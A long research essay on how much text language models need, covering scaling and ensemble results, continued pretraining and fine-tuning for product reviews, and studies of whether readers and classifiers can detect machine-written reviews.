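Baron and colleagues worked out how to divide limited computing power between larger models, more epochs and more ensemble members. On 100 million tokens, the lowest loss with the earlier recipe was 3.35. Theirs reached 3.27 with the same computing power, mostly through better settings, and less than 3.20 with ten times as much. The loss kept falling as they used more computing power, because adding members doesn't cause overfitting the way adding parameters does.

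### What loss on web text leaves out

Nearly all these results are losses on held-out web pages, averaged over many predictions that have little to do with writing a review. Xu and colleagues looked at the 0.1% of positions where hiding words had helped their largest model most. Of these, 63% were in the middle of a word or phrase that the model had to continue, and 16% were in foreign or transliterated text, so better predictions there would hardly improve a product review.

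A small change in loss can also come with a large change in a particular skill. Hiding words lowered that model's loss by only 0.03 nats, but raised its score on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about a passage, by 10.2 percentage points. Its score on SciQ, a set of science questions, rose by 2.2 points, and its scores on two of the eight measures didn't improve.

The savings seem to extend beyond loss to test scores. Mandal and colleagues tested their ensembles, without further training, on three sets of questions about science and physical common sense. Their largest run averaged 66.0%, compared with 64.4% for the separately trained models. They estimate that an ordinary model would need 16 times as much text to match the higher score, compared with 12.9 times when they estimate from loss. Kim and colleagues report that their best ensemble did 9% better on the same three tests than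 their best model without the stronger weight decay. They also used ensembles to continue training an existing model on mathematical web pages, and got better results with 4 billion tokens than the usual method did with 73 billion.

None of these tests requires a model to write anything. A model with a lower loss should write more natural sentences, but it may not stay on one product from beginning to end. Testing this would take little effort: the best Slowrun ensemble could write a hundred short texts for people to judge.

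### Better text and better model designs

Developers can also choose better text. An experiment published in September 2026 compared the gains from better text with those from better model designs between 2019 and 2025. The researchers took a published design and a public text collection for each year and trained small models on every combination. The designs ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from 2025. The earliest collection consisted of web pages linked on Reddit, and the latest was UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered sample of the web. The researchers scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

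The newest text reduced the computing power needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12.0, and the newest design reduced it by a factor of 3.7. With both, the reported yearly rate works out to a factor of about 15 over the six years, much less than the 44 that multiplying the separate gains would give.

A saving in computing power brings a smaller saving in text. In a run that balances model size against the amount of text, a developer who needs 15 times less computing power cuts each by a factor of about four. So six years of progress reduced the text needed at this scale by a factor of roughly four. Better text also comes from discarding most of a much larger collection, and the count of training tokens leaves out the rejected pages. Someone who starts with a small collection would have too little text left after discarding most of it.

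The models in this experiment were tiny by current standards, and the balance may be different for the largest models. A small model has limited capacity, so poor text harms it more than a large one. Some design changes also matter mainly because they keep very large training runs from failing, a benefit that wouldn't show up in an experiment on small models.

### What the 2026 loss records show

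In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its models, which developers almost never release. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that developers should use these losses to compare their models and agree on safety standards. He acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer view of the company's position.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own computer code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

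The record can't show whether OpenAI's models suddenly started learning more from each word, because it plots loss against date and leaves out each model's amount of training text, number of parameters and computing power. If one developer doubles its training text and another finds a way for its model to learn twice as much from the same text, their losses fall by about the same amount. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same losses plotted against the computing power used in training. That would separate the effect of bigger training runs from that of better ones, but measuring learning per word would also require the number of different tokens.

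Because the test material is code, a developer can also lower the loss by putting more code into the training text. Raschka mentions the choice of how much code to include among the unglamorous sources of progress in pretraining. A model trained on more code would predict OpenAI's software better without learning any faster, and it might be no better at predicting product reviews.

The slow early part of the curve may be misleading too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differed little, but that OpenAI changed its tokenizer in between. If the new tokenizer cuts text into longer tokens, the loss per token would hide some of the progress. Mowshowitz also reports that the held-out sample is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement,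 though Mowshowitz doubts this.

In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests an ordinary explanation for the acceleration, if it is real. OpenAI, gw suggests, had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and once it solved the problem, two years of accumulated research and several larger training runs arrived within months. On this account, much of the sudden fall comes from more computing power and from improvements that would otherwise have appeared gradually. gw offers this as the default explanation unless a better one is found, not as established fact.

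Anthropic published its own curve in December, which also shows pretraining loss falling over time. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss leaves out everything a model learns afterwards, when developers train it to solve problems and follow instructions. The curves therefore describe only part of what current models can do, and neither shows how much text the training took.

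### How much of the gap this closes

Llama 3.1 learned from 15,000 times as many words as a person does. Unlimited parameters alone would reduce that factor to about 1,300, if the Chinchilla law held that far. The best ensemble method alone would reduce it to about 1,200, if a saving measured on 100 million tokens also applied to trillions. Multiplying the two savings would count the gain from size twice, because the ensembles already consist of models that are very large for the amount of text they get.

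Nobody has tested whether the savings hold at that scale. Kim and colleagues fitted a scaling law to their results and expect the advantage to continue with more text. But Llama's corpus is 78,000 times the size of the one in their main experiments, and large ensembles of Llama-sized models would be extremely expensive.

The small experiments are more useful than the large ones for comparing models with people, because they use about as much text as a child hears. Their results support Patel's expectation that scaling alone won't close the gap. The best ensemble, trained on about 75 million words for hundreds of epochs, predicts text about as well as an ordinary model trained on one pass through a billion words. A model at that level still writes poorly by current standards. Like the BabyLM models, it might also be unable to learn reliably from examples in a prompt, although repeating the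 training text so many times could help.

However, the contest is less than a year old and reached a tenfold saving in under a month. It is too early to treat 12.9 as a limit on what better training can do, even if gains from the method behind it have begun to level off.

If the same 12.9-fold saving applied to reviews, the 2017 review model might have reached the same quality with roughly 6.4 million of its 82 million reviews. Those would still contain about 530 million words, several times what a child hears, and are far more reviews than anyone reads before writing one. A developer who wants to use only a few thousand reviews has to start with a model that has already learned English from other text.

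## How much domain text a pretrained model still needs

The 2017 review model had to learn everything from reviews, including how to spell. A model that has already trained on trillions of tokens of general text needs reviews only for what that text didn't teach it. A few examples can show it what a review looks like, but it needs billions of tokens to learn facts about thousands of products.

### What general text is worth

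Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how far general text can stand in for domain text, with computer code as the domain. They trained transformers of many sizes on code in the programming language Python. Some started from random parameters, and others had first trained on English. For each pretrained model, they worked out how much more Python a model of the same size would have needed, starting from scratch, to reach the same loss. They called this amount the effective data transferred. As long as Python was scarce, it followed a simple formula:

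D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

D_T is the effective data transferred and D_F is the amount of Python in the fine-tuning set, both measured in characters. N is the number of parameters. For transfer from English to Python, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38.

Suppose a model has 40 million parameters and gets 300,000 characters of Python, about as much text as 650 Amazon reviews. Then 300,000^0.18 is 9.7 and 40,000,000^0.38 is 774, so D_T is 19,000 × 9.7 × 774, or about 142 million characters. Pretraining on English is therefore worth 475 times as much Python as the model gets. In a run of this size that Hernandez and colleagues plotted, the factor was about 1,000, so the formula can be off by a factor of two.

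Ten times as much Python raises D_T by 50%, to 215 million characters, and the multiplier drops from 475 to 72. Ten times as many parameters raise D_T 2.4-fold, about as much as a hundred times as much Python would. When half of the general text was code in other programming languages, k rose to 210,000 and α fell to 0.096. Together, these changes make the transfer in this example nearly four times as large.

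Hernandez and colleagues also extended the formula to a model the size of GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) given 300 characters of examples. They estimated that a model trained from scratch would need about a billion characters to match it. If reviews behaved like Python, a pretrained model of that size would need less than one average review to perform as well as a model trained from scratch on 2.2 million. Reviews are much closer to general English than Python is, so the true figure could be higher. But Hernandez and colleagues call their estimate speculative. It goes far beyond the sizes they tested, and it treats examples in a prompt as fine-tuning data.

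The formula probably also overstates the benefit of pretraining. The models that started from scratch used settings meant for large general corpora. Stronger weight decay and ensembles can make a small corpus as useful as one several times larger, so the multiplier would be smaller against a better baseline. When Python was plentiful, pretraining hurt small models, which never caught up with small models trained only on Python, no matter how much Python they were trained on.

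The formula has no term for the amount of pretraining, but *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) accounts for it by predicting loss directly from the number of pretraining steps and fine-tuning examples. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the idea of effective data to decide how much text from each domain to put in a fine-tuning set. Hernandez and colleagues kept general text and domain text in separate stages, but experiments from 2026 show that the same domain text helps more when developers mix the two.

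### Billions of tokens of shopping text

Continued pretraining is the method that uses the most domain text. A developer keeps training a finished general model to predict the next token, now mostly on text from the domain. In *Don't Stop Pretraining*, Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) showed that this improved classification in four domains, including Amazon reviews, but they did not test writing.

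*Domain Adaptation of Foundation LLMs for e-Commerce* (Herold, Kozielski and colleagues, 2025) describes the same approach on a far larger scale at eBay. The team trained two sizes of Llama 3.1 on another trillion tokens each and named the results e-Llama. Half of the tokens were general text. The other half came from eBay's listings and product reviews, and from web pages about shopping that a classifier had picked out. The table gives English test scores before and after this training.

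| Test | 8 billion parameters, before | After | 70 billion parameters, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply a missing detail of a listing, such as the brand | 36.5 | 54.9 | 42.8 | 59.2 |
| Pick the listing with the true selling price out of four | 50.1 | 59.6 | 59.3 | 65.7 |
| Easier general tests | 71.8 | 71.6 | 76.6 | 76.3 |
| Harder general tests | 17.2 | 12.6 | 29.7 | 28.7 |

After the extra training, the small model did better on listings than the original large model. But its score on the harder general tests fell by over a quarter, while the large model's fell by one point. Herold and colleagues suspect that a small model has less capacity for new material, and that their general text was not as good as Meta's.

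Much less shopping text would have produced most of the gain. Herold and colleagues ran trials on an earlier Llama model with 8 billion parameters, using only 30 billion tokens and varying the share from e-commerce. With a 10% share, or 3 billion tokens, the average score on the shopping tests rose from 45.9 to 55.6. A full run on a trillion tokens, with 160 times as much shopping text, took the same model to 59.9, only about four points higher. Three billion tokens is a third of the 2014 Amazon review collection. A better training method might reduce the amount needed further, as the ensembles of Kim and colleagues did for mathematics.

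Starting from someone else's model also reduces the amount of general text a company needs. *LiLiuM* (Herold, Kozielski and colleagues, 2024) describes eBay's previous models, which the company trained from scratch on 3 trillion tokens.

All five of eBay's shopping tests concern facts about listings, and none requires the model to write a review. Facts are probably the main thing a model learns from this much text. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that how often a fact appears in the training text strongly predicts whether a model can recall it. The match isn't perfect, because a model can sometimes guess a fact from related text, as *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) points out. But a model is much more likely to know the wattage of a best-selling blender than of an obscure one, and old reviews won't help it with a blender that went on sale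 last week.

### Mixing a small corpus into pretraining

A developer with a few hundred thousand reviews doesn't have billions of tokens, so the model has to train on the same reviews many times. When a model trains only on a small corpus, the returns from repeating it start to shrink after about four passes. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this number changes when the scarce text is only a small part of the training mix.

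They made more than 2,000 training runs with models of 101 million to 805 million parameters. In the main experiments, the scarce text was German, from 50 million tokens to a billion, and the rest was English web text that never ran out. They repeated the test with French, Swahili, mathematical web pages, scientific papers and Wikipedia. The number of passes through the scarce text is:

r = h × D_total / D_target

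Here h is the share of the training mix that comes from the scarce text, D_total is the total number of training tokens and D_target is the number of tokens in the scarce corpus. With 50 million tokens of German, the best share was 9.5% for the smallest model and 1.9% for a model with 539 million parameters. Both models trained on about 100 tokens per parameter, which is 10 billion tokens for the smallest and 54 billion for the larger one, so each best share amounts to roughly 20 passes over the German text. Fifty million tokens would be about 450,000 reviews of the length in the 2014 Amazon collection.

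Across the experiments, the best number of passes reached 15 to 20, several times the usual limit. It was higher with longer training and smaller corpora, and was around 30 in one test with two scarce sources. More passes are useful here because the model also trains on general text. It has to predict thousands of other texts before it sees the same review again, which works against memorising.

Larger models memorised the German text sooner, so for a given length of training they did best with fewer passes over it. They still reached a lower loss than smaller models at every length of training. A developer with a small corpus should therefore use the larger model and repeat the corpus less.

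Sedova and colleagues turned these results into a formula. It counts every general token in full, discounts repeated domain tokens, and includes a setting for how much one domain token is worth compared with a general one. For German, they fitted the formula to the first half of training, and it explained 95% of the variation in loss in the second half. It explained only 65% for a model larger than any used in the fit. This is a reason for caution in applying it to models with hundreds of billions of parameters, on which nobody has tested it.

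They also compared repeating a small amount of excellent text with using more text of slightly lower quality. After 30 billion training tokens, the best 1% of a web collection gave a loss of 2.80, while the next-best 9% gave a lower loss of 2.33. By the same reasoning, a developer who wants a model to write blender reviews would do better to add reviews of other kitchen appliances than to repeat a few thousand blender reviews dozens of times.

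Mixing domain text into pretraining also makes later fine-tuning more effective. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), the data company DatologyAI used 300 million tokens each of chemistry, music notation and mathematical proofs. Some models trained on this text only in fine-tuning, while others also trained on it throughout pretraining, up to 33 times. The second group ended with a lower loss in all three domains and forgot less general knowledge. On proofs, a model from the second group with 1 billion parameters beat one from the first with 3 billion. On chemistry, which is closer to ordinary web text, the second group's loss was only 0.8% lower. Reviews are even closer to web text, so the gain for them would probably be small.

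Someone who downloads a finished model can't change its pretraining, but can mix general text into the fine-tuning. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, did this with 4 million tokens of domain text, equivalent to about 36,000 reviews, and got results that would otherwise have taken up to 1.87 times as much domain text. Running pretraining and fine-tuning on one continuous learning-rate schedule gave a larger gain, a factor of 2.8 to 9.9. Fine-tuning normally restarts the learning rate after pretraining has brought it down to zero, and the restart seems to make the domain text less effective. Kotha and Liang therefore ask developers to release a copy of each model from before that final decrease.

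### Fine-tuning on hundreds or thousands of examples

Most people who adapt a model have far fewer than 36,000 examples. *LIMA* (2023), by Chunting Zhou and colleagues, showed that 1,000 carefully chosen examples could turn a pretrained model into a capable assistant. They argued that the model had learned nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly taught it which format and style to use.

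Newer studies support the idea that a small set of examples can bring most of the improvement. *SFT-TA* (2025) fine-tuned models on 100 to 900 examples of thematic analysis, the task of finding the main themes in qualitative material. Most of the improvement came between 100 and 300 examples. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) trained models to predict how groups of people answer opinion polls. A random quarter of the data brought 72% to 78% of the total gain.

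More examples keep helping, though. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, used four sets of examples from customers of the AI company Baseten. On models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, tripling the number of examples lowered the loss in every experiment. The reduction depended mostly on the dataset and little on model size. The 2021 transfer formula predicts this. With its coefficients for Python, tripling D_F multiplies the effective data by 3^0.18, or 1.22, whatever the value of N, and a different domain would have a different exponent. The larger models did start from a better position and reached a lower loss on every dataset.

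Careful selection of examples matters less than the success of *LIMA* suggests, at least in mathematics. *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (2025) compared training on 1,000 worked solutions picked for their similarity to the test questions with training on 1,000 picked at random. Models trained on the selected set scored 33.6% on hard problems, and those trained on the random set scored 28.4%. Doubling the number of examples to 2,000 made a bigger difference, seven points, even though using the test questions to pick examples gave the selected set an unfair advantage.

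Studies disagree on whether repeating training examples helps. O'Neill and colleagues found that models overfit after about two epochs, their output stopped improving, and they got worse at following other instructions. Adding more examples didn't raise this limit. But *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that repetition helped a lot when models learned from long worked solutions. With training limited to 6,400 examples, counting repeats, models averaged 26% accuracy when trained on 400 solutions 16 times each, and 11% when trained on 6,400 different solutions once each.

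The difference in tasks probably explains this. A model can keep learning a method from long worked solutions after it has begun to memorise their wording. In O'Neill's tasks, the model had to get the wording itself right, and writing a review is more like that. Even in the repetition experiment, more examples helped when the number of passes stayed the same. With 16 passes, going from 400 solutions to 1,600 raised accuracy from 26% to 36%.

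None of these studies had a model write reviews. A reasonable guess from their results is that a few hundred reviews would teach a model the format and general tone, and a few thousand would refine both. A set that small mentions few products, so the model can learn hardly any product facts from it.

### A few reviews in the prompt

The easiest way to adapt a pretrained model to a domain is to put some examples in the prompt. Kusano (2025) tested this on Amazon reviews in *Few-Shot and Training-Free Review Generation via Conversational Prompting*. For each of 1,600 users, Kusano gave GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, five of the user's past reviews and had it write the next one. Kusano then compared the generated review with the real one using ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1.

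Another customer's review of the same product scores 0.12 on average, and the closest one scores about 0.23. When the prompt listed the user's five reviews, the model scored between 0.12 and 0.15. Its review fit the product but was little more like the user's own than another customer's would be. Kusano then presented the same five reviews as a conversation in which the model appeared to have written each one and the user had approved it. The score rose above 0.15 in every product category, and above 0.18 in some when the conversation also included rejected drafts. Changing the prompt's format therefore raised the score without any more text by the user.

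Word overlap is a harsh test because the prompt doesn't include whether this particular blender leaked, and no model could infer that from the user's style. *PeReGrINE* (2026), a benchmark built on the same Amazon data, separates matching the user's style from describing the product accurately. A model may catch the tone but miss details of the product if it has only the user's past reviews, or write something generic if it has only product information.

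Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, tested style more directly by fixing the content. They took texts by 400 ordinary people and gave each model a summary of a text, with or without five other samples by the same author. An automatic judge then decided whether the imitation and the original had the same author. These are the percentages of GPT-4o's imitations that passed:

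| Kind of text | Summary only | Summary and five samples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 93.1 | 95.3 |
| Emails | 85.0 | 96.2 |
| Forum posts | 56.7 | 63.7 |
| Blogs | 8.2 | 19.4 |

The high score for news is weak evidence of imitation, because the model did almost as well without any samples. The subject and the conventions of news writing were enough to satisfy the judge. Samples helped more with emails and blogs, but four out of five blog imitations still failed. Product reviews are informal and personal, so they are probably closer to the forum posts and blogs.

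Going from two samples to ten barely improved the scores, and picking samples on the same subject as the new text made them worse. Wang and colleagues suspect that such samples are too alike to show what is constant in a person's style. They used only programs to judge the writing, and they tested models from 2024 and 2025, so current models may copy better.

### Imitating a well-known author

Models did much better in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025). In that study, 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes imitated 50 celebrated authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang, in passages of up to 450 words. Each writer got 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the style and an outline of the content. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same prompt. For 30 living authors,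 the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on each author's complete works.

Readers then chose between a human passage and a machine passage without knowing which was which. The expert readers were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and the general readers were 516 people with college degrees. The table shows how often they chose the machine. (The paper gives odds ratios for the prompted models, which convert to the percentages in the third column.)

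| Readers | Question | 20 excerpts in the prompt | Fine-tuned on complete works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Experts | Better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers | Closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers | Better written | 57% | 70% |

The fine-tuning sets were small. At the prices Chakrabarty and colleagues give, the fine-tuning bills correspond to 0.9 million to 11 million tokens per author, probably counting several passes through the same books. The size of the set made no difference to readers' preferences, so even the smallest, with at most as much text as 8,000 Amazon reviews, was enough.

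The main difference between this study and Wang's is the method, which may explain why their results seem to contradict each other. When Chakrabarty and colleagues used only a prompt, expert readers rejected the imitations too. Wang and colleagues left out fine-tuning because ordinary users have too little text for it. Ten reviews supply about 1,100 tokens, around an eight-hundredth of the smallest author's set in Chakrabarty's study. Neither study tested the amounts in between.

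The authors being imitated also differ. GPT-4o's pretraining probably included Atwood's novels and a great deal of writing about them, which fine-tuning could build on. The model had no such head start with an anonymous blogger. The judges matter too, because general readers preferred the prompted models' prose to the experts' even when it was no closer to the author's style, whereas a program that checks authorship doesn't measure how pleasant the writing is.

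Chakrabarty's experiment is also a rare direct comparison of people and models on domain text. When both worked from the same 20 excerpts, expert readers preferred the people's writing nearly three times out of four. They preferred the model's writing only after it was trained on the authors' complete works. The writers may have already read the authors' books, and the model may have already been trained on them, so both may have had more than 20 excerpts to draw on.

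These results partly support both sides of the disagreement about pretrained models. A handful of examples is enough for a model to write in the form of a review, as people who stress prior knowledge expect. But a model has so far needed hundreds of thousands of tokens to acquire a lasting, recognisable voice, which is closer to Patel's view that new skills take a lot of training.

### The routes compared for product reviews

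The conversions to reviews below assume 110 tokens each, the average in the 2014 Amazon collection.

| Route | Domain text needed | What it teaches | How firm the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | About 3 billion tokens (27 million reviews) for most of the gain; eBay used some 500 billion | Product facts, along with format and tone | Good for facts about listings, but from one company and with no test of writing |
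| Reviews mixed into pretraining | 50 million to 1 billion tokens (450,000 to 9 million reviews), repeated up to 15 or 20 times | Format, tone and the facts that come up most often | Good for loss, but only in small models and on other kinds of text |
| Fine-tuning on reviews in general | A few hundred to a few thousand reviews | Format and general tone, with very few facts | Fair: several studies agree, none of them about reviews |
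| Fine-tuning on one writer | Up to 0.9 million tokens (8,000 reviews) | A personal voice | Good with human readers, but only for celebrated authors |
| Examples in the prompt | 2 to 10 reviews | Format and a little of the tone; facts only if the prompt supplies them | Fair: one study used Amazon reviews, with automatic scoring and an older model |

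## Whether readers can tell machine-written reviews from human ones

To test whether readers can tell a model's reviews from customers' reviews, researchers usually mix the two and ask people to sort them. Losses and test scores don't measure this. A model can pass the sorting test after training on surprisingly little text. It is much harder for a model to write a thousand reviews that look as if a thousand different customers wrote them, and reviews can pass either test without being true.

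### A network trained on 57 million words

Yao, Viswanath and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Crowdturfing Attacks and Defenses in Online Review Systems*, trained a recurrent network, one character at a time, on 617,000 five-star Yelp reviews of restaurants. They wanted to know whether such a network could replace the people businesses pay to write fake reviews, and how a review site could defend itself. The training text came to 57 million words, or 304 million characters, less than 1% of what OpenAI's Amazon model processed in the same year. At Frank's estimated rate, a child hears 57 million words by the age of eight or nine, although the network went through its text 20 times.

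Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, then looked at 20 reviews of a restaurant and marked any that seemed fake. On average, two or three of the 20 came from the network. Yao and colleagues collected 600 surveys, divided among five settings for how much randomness the network used. In the setting where workers did worst, they caught 16.2% of the machine-written reviews. In a second round of 400 surveys, workers also rated the usefulness of each review they thought was real. The network's reviews averaged 3.15 out of 5, and the customers' reviews averaged 3.28.

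Readers could tell machine-written reviews from human ones to some extent, though they rarely marked any review as fake. They marked only 16.2% of the machine-written reviews, but 40.6% of the reviews they marked were machine-written, compared with about 12.5% if they had marked reviews at random. These figures imply that they marked about 3.4% of the human reviews, so a machine-written review was nearly five times as likely to be marked.

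This is the closest thing to a published test of review writing on human-scale data. It suggests that the Amazon model, whose samples OpenAI never tested on readers, didn't need 82 million reviews to write ones that could pass as human-written on a shopping site. But five-star restaurant reviews are less varied than reviews of every product on Amazon, and they can be very general. One of the network's samples calls the food "always great" twice in five sentences without naming a dish. A separate program also replaced some of the network's food words with ones that suited the restaurant.

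### Readers against larger models

In later studies, models pretrained on far more text wrote the reviews, and readers did little or no better than guessing. In *The Turing test of online reviews*, Kovács (2024) gave GPT-4 real restaurant reviews from 2019 and had it write similar ones of the same restaurants. Participants earned a bonus if they sorted 16 out of 20 reviews correctly. Of the 151 participants, 6 earned it, according to AAU's *AI Can Write a More Believable Restaurant Review Than a Human Can*. Guessing would have produced about one winner, so a few people may have had some skill. In a second experiment, GPT-4 used ten customers' reviews of a restaurant to write a new one. Readers took GPT-4's reviews for human more often than they did real reviews, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *AI gives itself five stars*.

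Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, ran a similar test on product reviews. They gave o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, the title, features, description and price of each product, along with instructions based on an analysis of several thousand Amazon reviews. They mixed 25 of its reviews with 25 real ones from the home and kitchen section of Amazon Reviews 2023. A representative sample of 288 UK adults judged all 50, and 50.8% of their answers were correct.

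| Study | Writer | Human reviews taken for human | Machine reviews taken for human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Small recurrent network | about 97% | 84% |
| Kovács, second experiment | GPT-4 | 53% | 64% |
| Meng and colleagues | o1 | 66% | 64% |

The larger the difference between the last two columns, the better readers could tell the reviews apart. The difference was about 13 points for the 2017 network and less than 2 for o1, while readers of GPT-4's reviews were wrong more often than right. The comparison is rough, because half the reviews in Meng's test were machine-written but only an eighth of those in Yao's were. All three models are also old, so models from 2026 may do better than the table suggests.

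Fröhnel, Santelmann and Zarnekow (2025), in *Genuine or Fake*, got a similar result from 151 consumers who made 906 judgements. The consumers were right 53.2% of the time, which is only just within the range that guessing could produce. They did especially badly on negative machine-written reviews, perhaps because they mainly went by the number of stars and distrusted praise. That would also explain Meng's finding that readers were more likely to call a review fake the higher its rating, whether it was machine-written or real.

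Frequent use of language models may help readers detect machine-written reviews. Meng and colleagues found no link between accuracy and familiarity with language models, but on average their participants had used one occasionally at most. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025) reports that frequent users detect machine-written text accurately. That result concerns longer texts such as articles, which provide many more clues than short reviews. The real reviews in Meng's test averaged 36 words.

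Readers may also react to a difference they can't identify. Knight, Bart and Yang (2025) analysed restaurant reviews on Yelp and product reviews on Amazon, and found that readers thought less of reviews in which a detector found signs of AI. The same held when they compared reviews by one person before and after that person's use of AI changed. In experiments, readers also thought less of a review when told that AI had written it, whether or not it had. The findings don't cover AI reviews that the detector missed, and those may be the best ones. Still, they are a reason to doubt that an AI review is as useful as a customer's just because it passes for human.

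### Why one review at a time is a weak test

A program that stored one real review and printed it every time would pass all these tests if each reader saw it only once, though anyone who saw ten of its reviews would notice the repetition. Yao's network wasn't copying in this way. When Yao and colleagues set a plagiarism checker to clear 95% of real reviews, it cleared 96% of the network's. But a model can avoid copying and still write much the same review again and again, and readers who see only one review each can't detect this.

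A model whose individual reviews are hard to tell from customers' reviews can still be easy to recognise from a large set. Suppose a test identifies the source of a single review correctly 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. If a hundred reviews all come from the same source and the test's errors are independent, the majority verdict is right about 84% of the time. With a thousand reviews, it is right 99.9% of the time.

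Meng's reviews may show such differences. The machine-written ones averaged 66 words and 3.9 stars, and the real ones 36 words and 4.4 stars. Meng and colleagues treat the two sets as similar because none of the differences was statistically significant. But with only 25 reviews in each set, their test could detect a difference in length only if the share of reviews below some word count differed by about 40 percentage points between the sets. A real difference of the size they measured would be obvious in a few thousand reviews.

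#### Variety of wording

*Ghostwriters of the Marketplace*, which Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach presented at the 2026 ICWSM conference on social media, provides a much larger set of reviews. Six models, including versions of GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1, wrote 78,724 reviews of businesses, each from a short summary of a real Google review. Schäfer and colleagues compared these with customers' reviews on 200 measures of language.

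The machine-written reviews had a more varied vocabulary than the customers' reviews, with an average of 42 more distinct words and 8 more distinct adjectives. They also averaged 21 more punctuation marks. Based on the published statistics, a program that only counted punctuation marks could sort an equal mixture of the two kinds with 83% accuracy. Length may explain part of these differences, because the set allowed reviews of 100 to 300 words and the models' reviews averaged around 200 or more.

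These measures describe variety within a review, but a model could use a rich vocabulary to make the same points in every review. *Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Review Generation with Diverse Writing Styles Using LLMs* (2025) measures variety across a set of reviews, using measures first tried on 2.5 million real Amazon reviews. With a basic prompt, the generated reviews were shorter and more fragmented, with little expressive detail. More elaborate prompts produced a more natural mixture of short comments and long stories. The variety of a model's reviews therefore depends partly on the prompt, as well as on what the model has learned.

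#### Ratings and complaints

Studies of generated reviews mostly fix the spread of opinions in advance. Yao's network learned only from five-star reviews. Schäfer and colleagues asked for roughly equal numbers of positive, neutral and negative reviews, though real customers give far more five-star ratings than one-star ones. None of the reader studies had a model write hundreds of reviews of one product and compared its complaints with those of customers. If one blender in ten leaks, the real reviews will show it, but a model with only the product page would have to guess which faults the blender has and how common they are.

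The distribution of ratings can reveal the presence of machine-written reviews even when nobody can identify individual ones. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) examined 13.8 million reviews posted on Trustpilot in 2023 and 2024. The site marks some reviews as verified, meaning they are linked to a confirmed purchase or experience. The study compared verified and unverified reviews just before and just after OpenAI released new models or cut its prices. In the week after these events, unverified reviews became more negative relative to verified ones, with more one-star ratings and fewer five-star ratings. New models accounted for most of the effect.

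Lerman and colleagues think businesses may be using the models to attack competitors. They also point out that Trustpilot's filters may remove more of the fake praise, leaving the fake complaints in the data. Real customers without verified purchases may also have used the new models to write their complaints. The method detects a change across the whole set of reviews, and can't distinguish an invented complaint from a real one written with a model.

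#### Whether a person could pass

Imitating thousands of customers is a harder test than any person has to pass. Someone who wrote a thousand reviews under different names would probably give themselves away too, by their favourite phrases or by what they cared about. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 could name the account behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. Testing many reviews together is the right way to find out whether a model could replace a site's customers, but to compare a model with one writer, it would be fairer to use the same number of reviews from each.

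### What classifiers pick up

Programs trained to detect machine-written reviews can find differences in single reviews that readers miss. Yao and colleagues built one from two recurrent networks, one trained on machine-written reviews and the other on real ones. The program runs a new review through both and classifies it by which network has the lower loss. Yao and colleagues reasoned that a network of limited size can't retain everything in its training text, so the characters it chooses will differ slightly from those people choose. Their detector reached an F-score of 0.98 when trained on 120,000 reviews of each kind, and 0.80 when trained on 1,000 of each. The F-score combines the share of machine-written reviews caught with the share of flagged reviews that are machine-written, and a perfect detector scores 1. An older type of classifier, trained on fake reviews written by people,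 did much worse, and only 18% of the reviews it flagged were machine-written.

Detectors trained on reviews by larger models have also done well at identifying similar reviews. In *Detecting AI-Generated Reviews for Corporate Reputation Management*, Loke and GC trained a classifier that was 98.5% accurate on reviews by GPT-3.5, although each began with 20 words by a real customer. The classifier labelled almost 10% of 1,200 Amazon reviews from the months after ChatGPT's release as machine-written. That isn't a reliable estimate for Amazon as a whole, because they picked product categories known for fake reviews. The human reviews in the training set also dated from 2014 or earlier, and customers' writing has changed since then.

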